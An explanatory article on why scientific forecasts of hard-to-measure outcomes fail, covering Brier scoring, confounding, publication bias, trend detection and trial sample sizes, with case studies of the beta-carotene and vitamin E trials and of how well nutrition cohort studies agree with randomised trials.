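# Why forecasts of hard-to-measure outcomes in science often fail: lessons from nutrition, climate and other contested fields

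## What makes an outcome hard to forecast and a forecast hard to score

A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely an event is. Scientists use forecasts to test theories, and governments, doctors and ordinary people act on them. Their accuracy varies greatly between fields. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second. Nutrition researchers have predicted benefits from particular foods and vitamins that did not appear in later experiments, while climate scientists have predicted average global temperature well and several other quantities less well.

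Much of this variation comes from the outcomes themselves. An outcome is hard to measure when researchers observe it late, with large error, or only through a stand-in, such as blood cholesterol for heart attacks. Forecasters get poor feedback on such outcomes because results arrive slowly or are so mixed with chance and other causes that forecasters learn little from them. An astronomer can discover a faulty method at the next eclipse, while a nutrition researcher's faulty method may go unnoticed until after the researcher retires.

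Some systems also limit how accurate a forecast can be, however good the data. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) review attempts to work out that limit in *Predictability of Complex Systems*. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow with time, so a forecast for next week may be feasible when one for next year is not. They also point out that researchers can always propose some model that fits an event after it has happened, so a correct prediction supports a theory more strongly than a correct explanation does.

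### Forecasts and projections

Many scientific predictions are conditional. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes these conditional "projections" from predictions of what will actually happen. Its glossary in *Annex II* (2022) defines a climate prediction, or forecast, as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state, for instance over a season or a decade. A climate projection is the simulated response to a scenario of future emissions, and the scenario depends on assumptions about society and technology that may turn out false. The IPCC's *Annex I* (2023) adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

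In any field, not just climate science, a projection is a forecast that applies only if stated conditions hold. "This tank of petrol will get us home if you stay under 60" is a projection, and a driver who does 80 and runs out of petrol has not refuted it. To score a projection fairly, a critic has to check first whether the conditions held and, if they didn't, work out what the same method would have predicted under the actual conditions. A forecaster can abuse this by blaming any miss on the conditions. Stating the conditions in advance and measuring them separately from the outcome guards against that.

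Dietary advice is conditional too. A doctor who tells a patient that he will live longer if he gives up a food is making a projection. Nobody can check it on that patient, because nobody can see how long he would have lived on his old diet, so researchers can only compare groups.

### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she may still have been right, since three in ten such days should be dry. A single probability forecast is therefore difficult to verify, as the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns, and a scorer needs a set of them.

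A scorer who has a set of forecasts can check their calibration and resolution. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so claims given 70% come true about 70% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. In a town where it rains on 40% of days, a forecaster who says "40%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

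An early test by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau shows the opposite fault. His *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain less than a 20% chance, it rained 7% of the time; when they gave it 80% or more, it rained half the time. Their forecasts had some resolution, since they could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they were far too confident when they gave rain a high chance.

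Brier's paper also introduced the score that now carries his name. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here are five invented forecasts of rain:

| Day | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | 1 (rain) | 0.01 |
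| Tuesday | 0.8 | 1 (rain) | 0.04 |
| Wednesday | 0.7 | 0 (dry) | 0.49 |
| Thursday | 0.3 | 0 (dry) | 0.09 |
| Friday | 0.1 | 0 (dry) | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 0.64, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.128. Someone who said 50% every day would have scored 0.25. Wednesday alone supplies about three quarters of the total, because squaring punishes confident mistakes heavily. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his own scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice the modern ones.)

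Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she says so, and is right about the chance, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. If she rounds up to 100% to sound impressive, she can expect 0.30. Any forecast other than 70% would give her a worse expected score.

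A score also means little unless we know how hard the task was. Skill is accuracy relative to a simple rule, such as always forecasting "no change" or the usual frequency. It rained on two of the five days above, so a constant forecast of 40% would have scored 0.24. The forecaster's score of 0.128 is 47% lower, and that reduction is her skill relative to the rule. This comparison matters even more for rare events. If a disease strikes one person in a hundred each year, anyone who assigns every person a 1% chance will get a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of who will fall ill.

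The Brier score equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes, which reflects the difficulty of the task and is the event's frequency multiplied by the frequency of its absence. The forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa gives an example of an imaginary forecaster who makes 64 predictions and scores 0.199. The calibration penalty is 0.012, the resolution credit 0.061 and the uncertainty 0.249. Misjudging her own confidence added very little to her score, and nearly all of her remaining error came from her limited ability to tell one case from another.

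### Four ways to go wrong

Predictions in poorly measured fields go wrong because of chance variation, confounding, mismeasurement and selective publication. Collecting more data of the same kind reliably reduces only the error due to chance.

Chance variation can look like a real effect when there are few observations. A commuter who tries a new route for three mornings and saves four minutes a day may switch for good, but if traffic varies by more than four minutes from one morning to the next, the old route might have done just as well that week. Collecting more observations helps, but slowly. The typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times the data.

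Suppose that the pupils at a school who have private tutors get lower marks than their classmates. This could happen even if the tutors do no harm, because parents tend to hire them for children who are already struggling. This is called confounding, a false or distorted association that arises because the exposed (here, the tutored) differ from the unexposed in other causes of the outcome. Surveying a million pupils would give a very precise estimate of the misleading gap but would not remove the confounding.

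Measurement error can push a result in a particular direction, as when a man weighs himself barefoot before a diet and in shoes afterwards. Random error instead tends to make real differences between groups look smaller. If people recall their meals so loosely that many heavy eaters of a food are counted as light eaters, and vice versa, the two groups become more alike.

Errors in measuring the outcome also make forecast scores unreliable. A forecaster who was always certain and always right would have a perfect Brier score of 0, but if clerks recorded one outcome in ten wrongly, she would score 0.10 and could look worse than a rival with an easier task and better clerks. Weather verifiers usually ignore errors in their observations. According to the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group, this is acceptable when those errors are much smaller than the expected error of the forecast. Someone who checks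 a small predicted effect of diet against people's memories of what they ate cannot safely ignore errors in those memories.

Researchers and journals publish striking or positive findings more readily than null ones, so the published record overstates effects. This is called publication bias. Suppose twenty teams test a useless pill, each using the customary statistical test, which gives a useless treatment a positive result 5% of the time. On average, one team will get a positive result. If only that team publishes, a reader will find a single, favourable trial of the pill.

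Real effects get exaggerated in the same way. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero. If a treatment's true benefit equals one standard error and journals print only significant results, every benefit they print will be at least about twice the true one. Selection can also happen inside a single study, when researchers try several analyses and report the one that gave a significant result. According to the blog Replication Index, Simmons and colleagues showed in 2011 that such practices can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to more than 50% in some scenarios.

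### How long a trend takes to show

Even with none of these faults except chance, feedback can take decades. Take a climate that warms by 0.02°C a year, where each year's temperature also strays from the trend by a typical 0.1°C, independently of the years around it. A researcher fits a straight line through n years of data. The standard error of the line's slope, in °C a year, is

0.1 × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

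The quantity n(n² − 1)/12 is the sum of the squared distances of the years from the middle of the record. It grows roughly with the cube of n, because a longer record has more years and on average they lie further from the middle.

After ten years the standard error is 0.011, so the trend of 0.02 is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. The data do not rule out a flat climate, even after a decade of real warming. After twenty years the standard error is 0.0039 and the trend is about 5 standard errors from zero, which leaves very little doubt that the climate is warming.

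The true trend reaches two standard errors at about eleven years, but roughly half of all records that long would fall short of that threshold by chance. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), who studied environmental records such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, require a 90% chance of detection. The true trend must then be 3.3 standard errors from zero, which takes about fifteen years in the warming example.

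Warm years tend to follow warm years, so each new reading partly repeats the one before it and adds less information than an independent reading would. Correlated noise also produces runs of rising or falling values that look like trends, which makes a real trend harder to detect. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated the delay for monthly data. With a trend of 5% a decade and month-to-month noise of 10%, detection takes 16.3 years if the noise is uncorrelated, 23.4 years if the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5, and 33.3 years if it is 0.8.

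A correlation of 0.5 multiplies the standard error by about 1.7. In the twenty-year warming record, this would reduce the trend from about 5 standard errors to about 3. An analyst who ignored the correlation would still report 5 and be much too confident. A change of instrument or a volcanic eruption in the middle of a record can lengthen the time needed to detect a trend by half or more.

### Cohort studies, randomised trials and the price of an answer

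In health research, the delay comes mostly from waiting for people to fall ill or die. One of the two main study designs, the cohort study, follows people who chose their own exposure, such as their diet, and compares their later health. Researchers recruit volunteers, ask them what they eat, and later count the deaths. They usually report a relative risk, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. If 12 in 1,000 heavy eaters of a food die and 10 in 1,000 light eaters do, the relative risk is 1.2. A value of 1 would mean no difference.

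People who choose different diets also differ in other ways. Suppose that a food has no effect on health, that 30% of people who eat it smoke, compared with 20% of people who avoid it, and that smoking doubles the death rate. The eaters will then die at 1.3/1.2, or about 1.08, times the rate of the avoiders, so the food will appear to raise mortality by about 8%. Researchers can adjust for smoking if they have measured it well, but they can't adjust for differences they didn't think to ask about.

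In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the treatment, so smokers, the rich and the health-conscious fall into both groups in about equal proportions, as do people who differ in ways nobody has measured. If the trial runs properly, a later difference between the groups comes from the treatment or from chance.

To keep chance small, a trial of mortality needs deaths. Yung, Rufibach and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing events, not patients, maximizes power of the logrank test*, credit the statistician Schoenfeld with establishing that the effective sample size in such a trial is the number of events, whatever the number of patients. The arithmetic goes as follows. Suppose a treatment cuts the death rate by 10%, so that the ratio of the two rates is 0.9. With two groups of equal size and D deaths in total, the standard error of the logarithm of that ratio is about 2/√D. For a significant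 result, the estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting one (80% power, in the jargon), the true value has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in all. Solving for D gives

D = 4 × (2.8)² / (ln 0.9)² ≈ 2,800 deaths

If 5% of participants die during the trial, it needs about 56,000 people. The organisers can recruit more people for a shorter trial or fewer for a longer one, but the number of deaths needed stays the same. That number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. A 20% cut in the death rate would take about 630 deaths to detect, and a 5% cut nearly 12,000.

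Most foods and nutrients have small effects, and participants in diet trials shrink them further by not keeping to the diet. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, the organisers wanted the low-fat group to get 14% less of its energy from fat than the comparison group, but the difference was only 8%, according to *Factors associated with successful dietary changes in an energy-reduced Mediterranean diet intervention*. If a diet's benefit is proportional to the change people make, this shortfall roughly triples the number of deaths a trial needs to detect it. After eight years the trial had found no significant reduction in heart disease, cancer or total mortality, which could mean that the diet does nothing or that the two groups' diets were too similar to show an effect.

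Diet trials have other problems that drug trials mostly avoid, and Hickson, Papoutsakis and colleagues (2024) list several in *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions*. A vitamin pill can be tested against a placebo, but people generally know what they are eating. Someone who cuts carbohydrate will eat more fat or less fibre, and the researcher cannot easily tell which change mattered. Some questions, such as the effect of fibre on deaths from bowel cancer, would require unfeasibly long follow-up, and for others a trial would be unethical or too expensive. *Evidence-based practice within nutrition* adds that no comparison group can have zero exposure to a nutrient, whereas a placebo group has zero exposure to a new drug.

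For these reasons, as *Embracing complexity* notes, most of the evidence on nutrition and health has come from long-term cohort studies. Researchers disagree about how much to trust them. *A Fresh Look at Problem Areas in Research Methodology in Nutrition* argues that they can be as reliable as randomised trials and may often be more so. Hickson and colleagues claim only that a badly designed trial should not automatically outrank a well-designed cohort study. That seems right, since a trial can easily miss a real effect if too few participants die or if they ignore their diets. But a cohort's main advantage is its size, which protects only against chance. In a cohort of half a million people, the spurious 8% from smoking could still be statistically significant.

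## Beta-carotene and vitamin E: predictions that trials reversed

Beta-carotene is a pigment in carrots and leafy green vegetables that the body can convert into vitamin A. In the 1980s many researchers expected it to prevent cancer, especially lung cancer. In two large trials, smokers who took it got more lung cancer than those who didn't. Trials similarly reversed predictions about vitamin E, first for heart disease and later for prostate cancer.

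### Why the case looked strong

In 1981 the epidemiologist Richard Peto and colleagues suggested in *Nature* that beta-carotene in food might lower cancer rates. People with more retinol (vitamin A itself) in their blood got less cancer, and so did people who ate more beta-carotene. In developed countries, eating more retinol does little to raise the amount in the blood, so the first association gave no obvious way to prevent the disease. Eating more beta-carotene would be a way to prevent it if beta-carotene itself was the reason for the lower cancer rates. Peto and colleagues stated that condition and pointed out that controlled trials could test it.

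Over the next few years, many groups compared the diets or blood of people who got lung cancer with those of people who did not. Temple and Basu (1988) reviewed the results in *Does Beta-Carotene Prevent Cancer?* and concluded that people with a low intake had a 30% to 220% higher risk than otherwise similar people with a high intake. Researchers in Maryland used blood samples they had taken before anyone fell ill, so the cancer could not have changed the patients' diets. The group with the least beta-carotene in their blood had 2.2 times the lung cancer risk of the group with the most. A Chicago study found a sevenfold difference, but it included only 33 cancers.

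In the laboratory, Temple and Basu had roughly halved the number of mice that developed tumours by feeding them beta-carotene, though a similar experiment on rats had failed. Chemists could also offer a mechanism, since beta-carotene is an antioxidant and can neutralise reactive molecules that damage cells. Temple and Basu thought it "well on its way to being an important weapon" against cancer, but they wanted more research before anyone recommended pills.

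Temple and Basu also saw the main weakness in the evidence. People who eat a lot of beta-carotene eat a lot of green and yellow vegetables, so the protection might come from fibre, other plant chemicals or eating less meat. Smokers also eat less beta-carotene than other people and have less of it in their blood. But for lung cancer, Temple and Basu considered only beta-carotene and total vitamin A, and they chose beta-carotene because retinol in the blood had little or no relationship with the disease. That argument works only if one of the two must be the cause, and they had already listed other possible causes.

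According to a later review, *The Benefits and Risks of Certain Dietary Carotenoids*, most of these studies found a stronger association with fruit and vegetables than with carotenoids, the family of pigments that includes beta-carotene. We would expect this if beta-carotene were only a stand-in for something else about the people who ate vegetables. This evidence isn't decisive, because researchers may have measured vegetable intake more accurately than carotenoid intake.

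### Four large trials

Between 1993 and 1996 researchers reported four large randomised trials, which Blot (1997) compares in *Vitamin/Mineral Supplementation and Cancer Risk*.

| Trial | Participants | Beta-carotene | Typical length | Lung cancer in the beta-carotene group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linxian, China | 29,584 adults | 15 mg a day, with vitamin E and selenium | 5 years | About half the death rate, from only 31 deaths in all |
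| ATBC, Finland | 29,133 male smokers | 20 mg a day | 6 years | 18% more cases |
| CARET, United States | 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers | 30 mg a day, with vitamin A | 4 years | 28% more cases |
| Physicians' Health Study, United States | 22,071 male doctors | 50 mg every other day | 12 years | No significant difference |

Linxian was the most promising place to look for a benefit. *Nutrition intervention trials in Linxian, China* (1993) describes a county with one of the world's highest rates of cancer of the oesophagus and upper stomach, where people had long eaten too little of several vitamins and minerals. The researchers tested four combinations of nutrients, and three had no significant effect. Among people who took the fourth, which contained beta-carotene, vitamin E and selenium, total deaths were 9% lower and cancer deaths 13% lower.

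Nobody can tell from this which of the three ingredients helped, and the result for cancer was only just significant. If all four combinations were useless, at least one would still show a significant benefit by chance about 10% of the time. In a smaller Linxian trial, 3,318 people with precancerous changes took either a placebo or a pill of 26 vitamins and minerals for six years, and cancer deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups.

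The Finnish trial, known as ATBC, tested the prediction more directly. The men were aged 50 to 69 and had smoked about 20 cigarettes a day for 36 years on average. The trial randomly assigned them to beta-carotene, vitamin E, both or a placebo. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reports 876 lung cancers. Men who took beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancers than those who did not (95% confidence interval 3% to 36%) and 8% more deaths from all causes.

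Chance could have produced some of that excess, but it could not plausibly have hidden the expected benefit. With two equal groups and 876 cancers, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√876, or 0.068. The 18% excess is about 2.4 standard errors from no effect, which is good but not overwhelming evidence of harm. The mildest association in Temple and Basu's range is a 30% higher risk at low intake. If beta-carotene accounted for that difference, moving people from low to high intake should cut their risk by about 23%. The Finnish result is more than six standard errors from that prediction.

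CARET, the American trial in high-risk people, also unexpectedly found more lung cancer among those taking supplements. Omenn, Goodman and colleagues (1996) report in *Risk Factors for Lung Cancer and for Intervention Effects in CARET* that 5.9 people per 1,000 got lung cancer each year on the supplements, against 4.6 on the placebo. Deaths from all causes were 17% higher in the supplement group. The organisers stopped the pills 21 months early, partly because they already knew the Finnish result. CARET could not separate the effects of beta-carotene and vitamin A, because everyone in the treated group took both, and trials that stop early because of a striking result tend to exaggerate it. Still, its result agreed with the Finnish one, and pooling the two trials gives an excess of lung cancer of about 21%, some 3.4 standard errors from zero.

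The American doctors were much healthier, and only 11% of them smoked when they joined. Over about twelve years, beta-carotene had no significant effect on their rates of cancer or death. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for preformed vitamin A* reports only 178 lung cancers, 85 of them in the beta-carotene group. The trial therefore provides little evidence about smokers, but it lasted long enough to weaken the objection that the Finnish and CARET trials had ended before any benefit could appear.

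### Vitamin E

Researchers suspected that oxidation of the particles that carry cholesterol in the blood helps to clog arteries, and vitamin E makes those particles more resistant to oxidation. Results published in 1993 from two large American cohort studies, the Nurses' Health Study and the Health Professionals Follow-up Study, showed that people with the highest vitamin E intakes had about a third less coronary heart disease than those with the lowest, after adjustment for other risk factors. Within about a decade, nearly half of American adults were taking a supplement containing vitamin E.

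Trials did not confirm the prediction. In one of the largest, the HOPE trial (2000), 9,541 people at high risk of heart disease took 400 international units of vitamin E or a placebo daily for about four and a half years. The vitamin had no significant effect on heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. In *Nutrition and Disease*, Temple (2002) reviewed the early trials and found some evidence of fewer non-fatal heart problems, but deaths from heart disease had not fallen and total deaths had risen slightly.

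ATBC's one hopeful result was that the men who took vitamin E got 34% fewer prostate cancers, though it had no effect on lung cancer. A smaller American trial tested whether selenium prevented skin cancer in 1,312 people. It didn't, but the selenium group got 37% fewer cancers of other kinds and 63% fewer prostate cancers than the placebo group. In the same article that criticised the beta-carotene episode, Temple credited this line of research with identifying "a means of preventing much cancer cheaply and safely".

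The Selenium and Vitamin E Cancer Prevention Trial (SELECT) began testing both supplements in 35,533 men in 2001. Neither prevented prostate cancer, and by 2011 the men who took vitamin E alone had developed 17% more prostate cancer than the men on placebo. SELECT used about eight times the Finnish dose and enrolled few smokers, so the two trials do not contradict each other outright. But the Finnish researchers had designed their trial around lung cancer, and Blot tabulates five cancer outcomes for each of two supplements. Although randomisation protects against confounding, the most striking of ten results will still tend to be one that chance has exaggerated.

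### Why the expected benefit did not appear

A marker changes along with a cause but does not produce the outcome. A barometer's needle predicts rain, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. If beta-carotene in the blood is a marker of eating vegetables, or of living carefully, then people with high levels will get less cancer, but a pill that raises the level won't prevent cancer.

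People with high vitamin intakes live differently from people with low intakes. Temple cites figures from the Health Professionals Follow-up Study, in which the men with the lowest intakes of beta-carotene and vitamins C and E took half as much exercise as those with the highest and were 56% to 100% more likely to smoke. Researchers adjust for smoking, but questionnaires measure it crudely. Suppose heavy smokers get lung cancer three times as often as light smokers, and 60% of smokers who eat few vegetables smoke heavily, compared with 40% of those who eat many. A study that records only whether people smoke will then find that smokers who eat few vegetables have 2.2/1.8, or about 1.2, times the lung cancer risk of smokers who eat many, even if vegetables have no effect.

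Some evidence fits this account. *Phytochemicals in Cancer Treatment and Cancer Prevention* describes a pooled analysis that found the association between carotenoids and lung cancer only in current smokers. Among people who have never smoked, there is no smoking to mismeasure. Carotenoids might instead protect only against damage from smoke, though the Finnish trial makes that hard to believe of beta-carotene. However, *Lycopene, Carotenoids, and Retinoids in Cancer Chemoprevention* cites a cohort in which a related pigment, alpha-carotene, seemed more protective in people who had never smoked than in others.

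The epidemiologist Debbie Lawlor and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in 2004 that such confounding builds up over a lifetime. Someone who eats plenty of fruit at 60 is more likely to have had a comfortable childhood, a good education and a well-paid job, and adjusting for present habits removes only part of that advantage. Their best evidence is in a reply to critics, *Observational versus randomised trial evidence* (2004), which compared outcomes for the same difference in blood vitamin C, 15.7 micromoles per litre, in a European cohort and a British trial, the Heart Protection Study. The cohort suggested strong protection against death from heart disease, while the trial gave weak evidence of possible harm.

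The comparison matters because defenders of a failed prediction can usually say that the trial used the wrong dose, but here the dose, as measured in the blood, was the same. The trial's pills also contained vitamin E and beta-carotene, so harm from one vitamin could in principle have masked a benefit from another. That would be quite a coincidence, though, and the trial found no notable harm overall.

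ATBC allows an even closer comparison, because the same men provided both kinds of evidence. Those with more vitamin E in their blood at the start of the trial got 19% less lung cancer, according to the trade publication HBW Insight, and those who ate more of it got about 20% less. Yet the men randomly assigned to vitamin E pills got only 2% less than the others, with a confidence interval from 14% less to 12% more. Differences between countries, age groups or diagnostic methods cannot explain that gap. High vitamin E seems to have been a marker of lower lung cancer risk in these men rather than a cause of it.

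The trials don't settle whether vegetables prevent cancer, because they tested isolated nutrients. A carrot contains many other substances that might protect people, singly or in combination. If so, the cohort studies were right about food, and researchers were wrong only about which ingredient mattered. Temple drew roughly this conclusion in 2002 and recommended a diet high in fruit and vegetables as the surest way to prevent cancer. This could be true, but confounding by lifestyle would also make vegetables look protective, so the failure of the pills is not evidence that vegetables prevent cancer.

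The distinction between foods and pills does much less to explain the vitamin E results for heart disease. The cohort associations were strongest for supplements, so the trials tested roughly what the cohorts had observed. In a Wisconsin survey that Temple cites, people who chose to take supplements were better educated, thinner, more likely to exercise and more likely never to have smoked. These differences make confounding the better explanation for the failed vitamin E prediction, and they should make us more suspicious of the beta-carotene associations too.

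Poor nutrition may explain why the Linxian result was different. A supplement can correct a shortage, but most people in the Western cohorts didn't have one. Even the lowest fifth of the American health professionals typically got 92 mg of vitamin C a day, which Temple considers adequate. This explanation is plausible, but the Linxian trial also used different ingredients, involved different cancers and included few heavy smokers, and one trial isn't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

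### Why smokers were harmed

Beta-carotene raised lung cancer rates in two randomised trials. Confounding explains why a pill with no benefit had seemed to help, but the harm needs a separate explanation.

The leading explanation for the harm is that very high doses of beta-carotene behave differently in smokers' lungs. The pills in ATBC and CARET raised blood levels to about ten times those typical from diet, as *Carotenoids and Markers of Oxidative Stress in Human Observational Studies* notes. At high oxygen levels and in the presence of smoke, beta-carotene may promote oxidation instead of preventing it. Participants in the Physicians' Health Study and the Heart Protection Study reached lower blood levels and showed no such harm.

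The subgroup results point in the same direction. In ATBC, lung cancer was 25% more common with beta-carotene among men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day, and 3% less common among lighter smokers. In CARET, the excess was 40% among current smokers and 4% among former smokers. These differences are less certain than they look. CARET recorded only 115 lung cancers among former smokers, and chance could easily produce the gap between its two figures, which is about 1.3 standard errors. Both trials also found a larger excess among drinkers, but Omenn and colleagues caution that they did not adjust CARET's alcohol result for multiple comparisons.

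High blood levels of beta-carotene alone do not seem to be enough to cause harm. In a trial of about 1,700 skin cancer patients, those who took 50 mg a day reached blood levels like those in the two trials that found harm. There were 38 cancer deaths with beta-carotene and 44 with placebo, far too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A high dose combined with smoking remains the best explanation for the harm, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that beta-carotene lacked the expected benefit.

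### What changed afterwards

According to Blot, researchers had almost dismissed the possibility of serious harm before the Finnish trial. Omenn and colleagues concluded that anyone recommending a vitamin supplement to any population should first show that it is safe and effective. Researchers kept looking for a protective ingredient, and by 2002 many had moved on to other carotenoids such as lutein and lycopene. Favourable cohort results for these carotenoids deserve the same caution that beta-carotene should have received in 1988.

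The lung cancer results created a problem for eye doctors, because a supplement that slowed age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, contained beta-carotene. *Antioxidants in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* describes how those results arrived while the original eye trial was still running. Researchers then tested lutein and a similar pigment, zeaxanthin, as replacements in a second trial, AREDS2. Ten-year results published in 2022 showed that people assigned to beta-carotene had nearly twice the odds of lung cancer of those who were not, while lutein and zeaxanthin brought no significant increase. The organisers had not given beta-carotene to current smokers, so former smokers may also be at risk, even at a dose of 15 mg a day. The number of cancers was small, and the true increase could be much lower.

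Meta-analyses from 2022 to 2024 found 18% to 24% more lung cancer among smokers who take beta-carotene, according to the review *From laboratory to clinic*. Pooling only ATBC and CARET gives a similar figure, 21%, because those two trials supply most of the cancers in any such analysis. The review also reports that the harm does not depend on dose, but the doses studied, 20 to 30 mg, cover too narrow a range to show that. Clinical guidelines now tell smokers and people with past asbestos exposure not to take beta-carotene. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors, recommended against both beta-carotene and vitamin E for anyone hoping to prevent cancer or heart disease.

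## How often nutrition cohort studies agree with trials

Beta-carotene and vitamin E are well known partly because predictions about them failed, so these two cases can't show how often such predictions fail. Researchers who have looked at many studies together have got very different results. In 2011 the statisticians S. Stanley Young and Alan Karr collected 52 claims from observational studies (cohort studies and others in which nobody assigns the exposure) that randomised trials later tested, and found that none held up. In January 2025 Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues compared 64 pairs of trials and cohort studies in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* and found that their results agreed almost exactly on average.

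Both findings can be right, because the two teams chose their claims differently and meant different things by agreement.

### Fifty-two claims and no confirmations

*Are Medical Articles True on Health, Disease?* (Young and Miller, 2014) describes the earlier count of 52 claims, which came from 12 articles in prominent journals. The trials, many of them large, confirmed none of the claims and found a significant effect in the opposite direction for five.

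Young and Karr's count of zero confirmed claims out of 52 makes sense only if they required a statistically significant result, because about half of the trial results would have leaned the claimed way by luck even if every treatment had been useless. By that standard, 52 useless treatments would produce about 1.3 confirmations by chance, so zero is unsurprising. If every claim had been true and every trial had had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 42 claims would have been confirmed. Most of the claims were therefore probably false or badly exaggerated. Five results were significant in the opposite direction, compared with the 1.3 expected by chance, which suggests that some treatments did harm, as beta-carotene did in smokers.

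The 52 claims are not a random sample, though. Trials of diet and disease are so expensive that organisers test few claims, and they prefer claims about substances they can put in a pill. A trial that overturns a popular belief is probably also more likely to reach a prominent journal than one that confirms it. The articles average more than four claims each, so a fault in one trial could make several claims fail at once.

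Young and Miller cite a second count, by the medical researcher John Ioannidis, of highly cited papers in major medical journals. Later research supported 19 of 28 claims from randomised trials but only one of six from observational studies, a very small sample. Five of the six observational papers reported p-values, which ranged from 0.015 down to 0.0001. A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least that strong by chance if there were no effect, so chance was an unlikely explanation for most of these associations. Trials still failed to confirm them, which can happen because a small p-value does not rule out confounding.

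### The ratio of risk ratios

Stadelmaier and colleagues measured how far each trial's result was from the cohort's, rather than checking whether the trial had found a significant effect. They used a ratio of risk ratios, which is the trial's relative risk divided by the cohort's.

In an invented example, people in a cohort study who eat nuts daily have a relative risk of heart disease of 0.80 compared with people who eat none (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89). In a trial, people assigned to eat nuts have a relative risk of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.13). The ratio of the trial's relative risk to the cohort's is 0.92/0.80, or 1.15. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two estimates were the same. Here it is above 1 because the estimated benefit was smaller in the trial.

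To see whether chance could explain the gap, we work with logarithms, as in the trial calculations earlier. The confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.054 for the cohort and 0.105 for the trial. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.054² + 0.105²) ≈ 0.118

The logarithm of 1.15 is 0.14, only 1.2 standard errors from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.91 to 1.45, which includes 1, so the two studies' results do not differ significantly.

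Young and Karr would have scored this pair as a failure because the trial found no significant benefit, while Stadelmaier and colleagues would have scored it as agreement because the trial's result did not differ significantly from the cohort's. The trial is too imprecise to distinguish a 20% reduction in heart disease from no reduction. With enough pairs like this one, a critic could report that trials never confirm cohort studies, and a defender could use the same data to report that trials never contradict them.

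A pooled ratio is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the ratios from many pairs, with more weight given to the more precise ones, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If one trial gives a relative risk 25% higher than its cohort's and another gives one 20% lower, the ratios are 1.25 and 0.80, which average to exactly 1 when weighted equally. The ratio also doesn't show what the two relative risks were. Schwingshackl, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort*, point out that a ratio of 1.06 could come from a trial at 0.95 and a cohort at 0.90, which both lean towards benefit, or from a trial at 1.06 and a cohort at 1.00.

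### Sixty-four matched pairs

Stadelmaier and colleagues started with 183 questions for which systematic reviews had gathered both trials and cohort studies. They dropped any question where the two had studied different things, such as vitamin C pills in the trials and vitamin C from food in the cohorts. For each remaining question, they took the trial with the longest follow-up, or the largest if several tied. Two reviewers independently picked the cohort study that best matched it in population, exposure, comparison and outcome. Where doses differed, the team tried to convert the results to the trial's dose.

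This left 64 pairs, built from 35 trials and 31 cohort studies with a total of 4.1 million participants. The reviewers rated the trial and cohort questions as more or less identical in 13 pairs, similar in 46 and only broadly similar in five. The typical trial had 2,342 participants and the typical cohort 29,361.

In 54 pairs the outcome was an event such as a diagnosis or a death, so the team could calculate a ratio of risk ratios. The pooled ratio was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.10. On average, the trials gave neither higher nor lower relative risks than the cohorts. The two results differed significantly in nine pairs. Chance alone would produce about three such pairs if the trial and cohort in each pair were estimating the same quantity, so some of the disagreements are probably real. In many of the other 45 pairs, the trial was too small to reveal a disagreement.

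The trial and the cohort found effects in the same direction in 32 of the 54 pairs (59%), which is what we would expect if their results were unrelated. The relative risk was below 1 in 38 of the trials and 40 of the cohorts, so if trials were matched with cohorts at random, about 32 pairs would still agree in direction, give or take three.

This is weaker evidence against the cohorts than it looks, because studies of small effects often disagree in direction by chance. If a vitamin has no effect, two unbiased studies will disagree half the time. The trial might give a relative risk of 0.98 and the cohort 1.02, which counts as a disagreement even though both are close to the true value of 1. If the vitamin reduces risk by 5% and each study has a standard error of 0.1, each will get the direction wrong about 30% of the time, and the two will disagree in about 42% of pairs. The count of 32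 shows that the cohorts did little to predict the direction of the trials, but we can't tell from it whether the cohorts were biased or the true effects were small or absent.

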